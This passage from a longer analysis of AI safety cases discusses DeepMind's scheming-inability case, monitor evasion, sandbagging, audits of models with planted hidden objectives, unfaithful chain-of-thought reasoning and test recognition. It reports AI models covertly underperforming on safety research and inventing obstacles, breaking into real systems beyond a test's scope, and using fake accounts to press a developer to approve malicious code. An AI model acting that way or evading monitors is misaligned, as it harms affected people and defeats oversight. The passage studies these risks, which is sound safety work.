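In 2025, Barrett and colleagues showed how to fill such a gap, using hypothetical details. In their example, the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. This claim rests on three activities (monitoring, revising the safety case and carrying out the emergency protocol) and on a warrant that the developer performs them one after another without delay. A successful rehearsal supports the claim about the emergency protocol. They then add a defeater, evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure.

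The developer also has to show that an attack could not do too much damage within those seven days. For this, Barrett and colleagues use a substitution:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Useful claim | A novel attack that uses AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days |
| Warrant | A separate theory justifies inferring this from past attacks |
| Measured claim | No past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection |

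Almost all the difficulty is in the warrant, because one claim is about past attacks and the other is about future attacks involving AI, which may make them faster or more numerous. The seven days also start at different times. The developer's seven days include the time needed to detect the attack, but the historical losses are counted only from detection, so they omit any earlier damage.

Even a perfect match would leave statistical uncertainty. If the record contained 40 novel attacks and none exceeded $1 billion, the true proportion that exceed that limit could still be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that future attacks resemble past ones, which is what the warrant has to establish.

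Barrett and colleagues note that their fragment is incomplete and counts only financial harm. It still improves on the original because a reviewer can now dispute the seven days, the billion dollars or the comparison with history. It also shows how much an author has to establish, even before considering the 99.3% confidence that each component of such a fragment would need.

### DeepMind's case that Gemini could not scheme

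In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a *scheming* inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in use inside the company. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A year later, six outsiders examined the case with Assurance 2.0, which took about four person-months. They published their findings as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

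DeepMind's argument uses two capabilities. *Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and *situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Let H be "the model causes severe harm", T be "it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans" and A be "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is:

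H → (T and A)

not T, or not A

therefore, not H

The argument is logically valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. If severe harm requires both capabilities and the model lacks either one, the model can't cause severe harm.

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces. In another, it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Gemini did poorly on both, and the reviewers considered these two tests the best evidence in the case. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The reviewers counted the remaining two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time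 without detection, although the result may reflect persuasion more than stealth.

The reviewers counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model that understood its situation might still fail to change the file because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

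They then judged how strongly the results supported the narrow claims and the broad ones:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It failed the situational-awareness tests | Moderate |
| It lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence is weaker for the useful claim than for the measured one, largely because DeepMind mainly tested the base model in isolation. Inside a company, the model would be part of a larger system with memory, tools, access permissions and monitors. The reviewers diagrammed such a system with eleven components, and the tests covered one of them. The other components could make up for what the model lacks. For example, the model could learn where it was running from instructions and stored notes, and monitors that check one action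 at a time could miss a long series of harmless-looking actions.

Companies that build products with a frontier model have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could include in their own safety cases, but that developers don't currently provide one.

### Does severe harm require stealth?

DeepMind's first premise depends partly on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops nearly all people from causing severe harm, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight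 Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital's loss is not, at least by the reviewers' definition, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion. Both accidents show that a bad change can get past ordinary checks, and a model that makes thousands of changes would have more chances to get one through than an employee would. However, they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

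Because the second premise uses "or", the argument survives if only one set of tests is misleading. How much confidence this adds depends on whether the doubts about the two halves are independent. If they are, 80% confidence in each half gives 96% confidence that at least one holds. But both halves could be wrong together if Gemini deliberately failed the tests or the testers elicited its abilities badly, and the figure could then fall to 80%. DeepMind acknowledged both possibilities but did not rule them out.

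Some of the review's complaints apply only if DeepMind used the case to decide on a deployment, which the reviewers could not establish. A research paper, for example, doesn't need a complete hazard log. The gap between the tested model and the deployed system matters either way, because DeepMind's main claim is about deployment. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for listing many of the defeaters itself.

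One of the review's broader objections is that DeepMind had evidence about the product but little about how the company trains, changes and supervises its models. The hospital's file had the opposite problem, with process evidence but nothing about the product.

### Is it enough to find no problem at release?

Feakins and colleagues make a similar objection to the whole field, arguing that most safety cases for frontier AI treat a model as safe because its developers found nothing wrong with it at release. Aircraft manufacturers test their planes, but they also argue from design decisions, made long before the tests, that reduced the chance of an accident. A safety case in that tradition begins with development and continues until the system is retired. Without that continuing work, it can become what Haddon-Cave described as "paper safety".

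They sketch an alternative in GSN for two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer would base its argument on measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, this might mean limiting dangerous material in the training data, training the model to refuse, adding further safeguards and recording who accepts the remaining risk.

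Defenders of frontier safety cases could reply that Goemans and colleagues explicitly wrote their template for deployment decisions and included monitoring and revision after release. This answers part of the criticism but leaves out the decisions made in training. Defenders could also point out that nobody can yet infer a model's abilities from its design, so the argument has to rely more on tests. That explains why developers use tests but doesn't make the tests sufficient.

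A stronger reply is that evidence from development also has a gap. Removing texts about pathogens from the training data is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the model can't help make a weapon. The model may have learned enough from other texts, so somebody still has to test it. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages also come from tests, so the same questions about proxy tasks and elicitation apply to them.

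The two kinds of evidence can still support each other. A model's failure on a weapons test justifies more confidence if its developers had removed the relevant training data than if the failure is unexplained. The sketch by Feakins and colleagues doesn't yet demonstrate this for any particular model, since its evidence comes from published research. A developer would have to replace each piece of that evidence with records from its own system.

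### How quickly the claim expires

DeepMind limited its case to Gemini's immediate successors over the next four months. The external reviewers wanted the case to expire under measurable conditions instead of on a set date, because developers are deliberately improving the abilities that scheming depends on. Planning ahead and understanding what other people know make a model both more useful and better at deception.

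Tests of cyberattack capability show how little time a developer may have. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations, the hardest of which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by 1 December, two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulation in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

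Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. With 95% confidence, the model's success rate on this network is above about 78%. This figure doesn't carry over directly to real companies because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

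These caveats limit the claim that the model could break into a defended company, but they do little to support an inability claim. One success is enough to show that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues built their template around AI models that help human attackers and described autonomous attacks as speculative. A developer who reused those risk models two years later without adding autonomous attacks would be testing for the wrong danger.

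Scores on short challenges were a poor predictor of the change. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On the institute's network, Sol never succeeded and Astra always did. Models that score within six points of each other near the top of a short test can differ greatly in what they can do over several hours.

Irregular also reported that the capabilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute, since the two may have meant different things by a hardened target. Irregular's statement can still be true of its own tests, but anyone who had used it to claim that GPT-6 Astra *cannot* break into a hardened network would have had to withdraw that claim in December.

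OpenAI had already stopped relying on inability claims. Its "Critical" threshold covers models that can, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Admitting that its tests could no longer support the inability claim was enough reason to abandon it, without proof that Astra was dangerous.

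The argument then has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate alone can't show that the safeguards stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. A safety case would have to show that these measures stop such an attacker.

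### A model that does less than it can

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be able to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) makes that assumption much harder to defend. After seeing GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research, staff gave it matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to improve AI capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two versions.

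Testers can see and record an open refusal, but if a model underperforms without openly refusing, the result looks like a lack of ability. A developer who reports a low score therefore also needs evidence that the model was performing as well as it could.

Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model on successful examples, because a model that is hiding an ability should have difficulty continuing to do so. They acknowledge that this can fail if the examples don't suit the model or if it doesn't generalise from them. Testers could also describe the same hacking challenges to the model in two ways, as an attack and as routine maintenance. Suppose, with invented figures, that it solves 25% of the challenges described as an attack and 40% of those described as maintenance. The lower score understates what the model can do by more than a third, and a tester who ran only the attack version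 would have no reason to suspect it. Such a gap would be a clear warning, but a model that held back equally in both versions would not show one.

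## What follows when a search for misalignment finds nothing

Before releasing a model, developers now search it for misalignment, meaning tendencies to act in ways they did not intend and would object to. They put the model in situations where it could misbehave, read what it writes while it works, and use interpretability tools to examine the numbers inside the network. A developer who finds nothing may overstate the result by writing, "We ran interpretability tools and alignment tests and found no misalignment, so the model is aligned."

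"We searched for misalignment and found none" is better than "we ran SHAP" because it includes a result. But a poor search may find nothing even when the model is misaligned. Similarly, blood cultures often come back negative in patients who have sepsis. The strength of the developer's inference that the model isn't misaligned depends mainly on how often the same search finds misalignment when it is present.

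### What a clean result is worth

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that the search reports a fault if the model has one. Let f be the false alarm rate, the probability that it reports a fault if the model has none. A clean result changes the odds that the model has no fault:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − f) / (1 − d)

The fraction compares how often a sound model passes the search with how often a faulty one does. Its logarithm is Good's confirmation measure.

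Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a fault, so the odds are 9 to 1 that it has none. If the search detects 50% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of sound models, the factor is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The odds rise to 17.1 to 1, and the chance of a fault falls only to about 5.5%. With the same starting point and false alarm rate, other detection rates give:

| Detection rate | Factor | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
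|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 95 | 0.1% |

In the top row, the search flags sound and faulty models equally often, so its clean result is worth nothing.

The 10% is a judgement, since nobody has a large collection of frontier models with known faults. Two outside reviewers of DeepMind's inability case used confirmation theory to weigh some of its evidence. They found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful", according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The formula is likewise more useful for showing which number is missing from the developer's sentence than for calculating a final probability.

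### Planting faults to measure detection

Researchers can estimate a search's detection rate by planting faults, as they did to test saliency maps. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams looked for the model's objective without being told what it was, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Outside evaluators who can't see a developer's training data may be in the same position as that team. Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a detection rate from 19% to 99%, and all four attempts were on the same model.

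Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger version with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with the help of an extra tool, and finished by making ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The last column applies the formula to their results, again assuming a 10% chance of a fault and 5% false alarms:

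| Search | Detection rate | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, all models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Average over all tools, hardest type of model | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The best tool used a second AI model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. It worked very well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which type is most like a future frontier model, so a developer can't simply rely on the most favourable result.

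These rates don't fit the formula exactly. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. The agent would have made ten guesses about a sound model too, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and each investigation was short. A stronger agent with more time would probably find more.

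The experiment also shows why "we ran interpretability tools" is a poor description of a search. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest. When the agent had this tool, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions and the agent followed these false leads. The agent also never called a simple text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A developer therefore needs the detection rate of the whole search, including the people or agents who carry it out, and can't infer it from how well a tool performs alone.

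### Why natural faults may be different

A planted fault is usually one behaviour that a researcher described and trained into a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely during ordinary training. Researchers can also plant only the faults they can imagine.

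Some faults that surfaced in 2026 looked quite different from the planted ones. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Neither alignment problem is a secret loyalty or a hidden objective, so an auditor who is very good at finding those could still miss a model that goes too far when trying to finish its assignment.

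Anthropic's search for further incidents shows that a clean result can depend on where people looked. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, and doubts that it would notice other problems.

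Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding known incidents again is a useful check because nobody created them for the purpose. But there were only four, and a search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may have been unusually alike, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search. The result is good evidence that there were not many similar break-ins, but very little evidence about other kinds of misalignment.

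### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to look for misalignment, but this works only if the chain of thought faithfully reflects what produced the behaviour.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions to test whether models would mention them in their written reasoning. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had changed it.

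Those models are now old, and newer ones seem to be getting harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore overstate the rate for this year's.

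One defence of reading a model's reasoning is that a misaligned model would eventually leave a visible sign. If each of ten harmful episodes had an independent 25% chance of leaving one, the chance of seeing at least one would be 94%. Anthropic argues similarly about harm inside the company. In thezvi's sceptical summary, a model would have to think about such harm so much to succeed even once that someone would catch it. The 94% figure holds only if the chances are independent. If a model consistently leaves out a certain kind of reason, reading ten transcripts is no more likely to uncover it than reading one.

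*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and recommends reading models' reasoning alongside other safety methods. This is sensible, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula. Many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### When a model recognises the test

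If a model can tell that it is being tested, a clean result is weaker evidence that the model is sound. Recognising the test may make a faulty model behave well but doesn't change how a sound one behaves, so it lowers the detection rate without affecting the false alarm rate. In the first example, suppose that a faulty model recognised the search half the time and showed nothing wrong when it did. The detection rate would fall from 50% to 25%, and a clean result would reduce the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 8%.

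In August 2026, AISI reported on a hacking test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The cause could be better training, or the newer models may have realised they were being evaluated.

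If training explains the improvement, the newer models' results are evidence that they would behave well in ordinary use, but if the models are recognising that they are being tested, the results are almost no evidence of that. Testers can't tell which explanation is right from the results alone, so they have to vary something else, such as how realistic the task looks, and see whether the good behaviour persists.

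People searching a model for misalignment need to know when it recognises a test, and the model may not say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that can help. The tool takes an activation, a long list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model translates the list into English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the English alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction.

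During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model apparently took a situation for a test without saying so. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports such cases on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Nobody can check this figure directly, because the model's "beliefs" are not observable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the tool's readings changed as expected. The tool flagged test recognition more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the test material more realistic. This supports the claim that the tool detects something related to recognition, but the true rate could be well above or below 26%.

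The tool's English descriptions can be inaccurate. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate, so it relies on the reconstruction. A good reconstruction shows that the second copy can recover the activations from the English, but not that a person will understand the English correctly. The descriptions captured only about 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so even if the English contains nothing alarming, the remaining 20–40% is unexamined.

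### How Anthropic words its claims

In its published risk assessments, Anthropic does not infer that a model is aligned from finding no misalignment. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The report came with an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

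Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the claim into smaller ones. It defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context, whether or not anyone can observe it. By that definition, Anthropic already knows of some misalignment in its models, and it argues that the expected harm is low. The report treats unknown misalignment separately and distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which affects a broad range of inputs, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

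For the pervasive kind, Anthropic claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". It gives four grounds, each with its own grade:

| Ground | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training of these models | Somewhat unlikely |
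| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

The alignment assessment, which includes the tests, is only one of four grounds, and by itself it supports "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely". Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it thinks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims add up to a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" to allow for uncertainty.

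Four moderate grounds can together provide strong support if they fail for different reasons. But several of Anthropic's claims depend on the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

An invented example shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose a developer runs four searches, each with a 50% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, on a model with a 10% chance of a fault. If the searches miss faults independently, four clean results reduce that chance to about 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a fault, if the model has one, would be invisible to all four. The same results then reduce the chance only to about 3.3%, and further searches with the same blind spot could never bring it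 below 2%.

In October, METR reviewed this part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. That is closer to an inability argument than to evidence of alignment, and it will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a doubt about the detection rate in the formula.

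METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers with this kind of access can judge whether an argument is coherent better than whether its facts are complete. Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

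### Searches that fail for different reasons

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining how networks work to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Tools that turn activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

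Tools that read a model's activations can still be valuable as a second or third check, because their mistakes may have different causes from those of other methods. Someone who reads the model's written reasoning will miss whatever the model doesn't write down. These tools aren't limited to what the model writes, though they may invent details.

Experiments have not yet established how independent these methods are. In *AuditBench*, tools that examined a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results with their newer tool. It helped agents find the cause of the misalignment in the model from the 2025 auditing exercise, even without its training data, but this result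 covers only one model with one planted fault.

As with attribution, an interpretability finding is more convincing when people can check it in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The activation tool suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, so researchers looked at the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

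A clean result offers nothing comparable to inspect, so a developer has to report how well the search works. In an invented example, a team finds no severe misalignment in a new model. Using the same tools, the team had previously found 12 of 20 planted faults and raised a false alarm on one of 20 sound models. Its observed detection rate is 60%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a clean result would reduce a 10% chance of a fault to between 2% and 7%.

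This measured claim still depends on the assumption that the team would find natural faults about as often as planted ones. Developers could begin to test this assumption by keeping model versions in which natural faults appeared, such as the one that answered in Russian, and giving them to auditors who don't know what is wrong.
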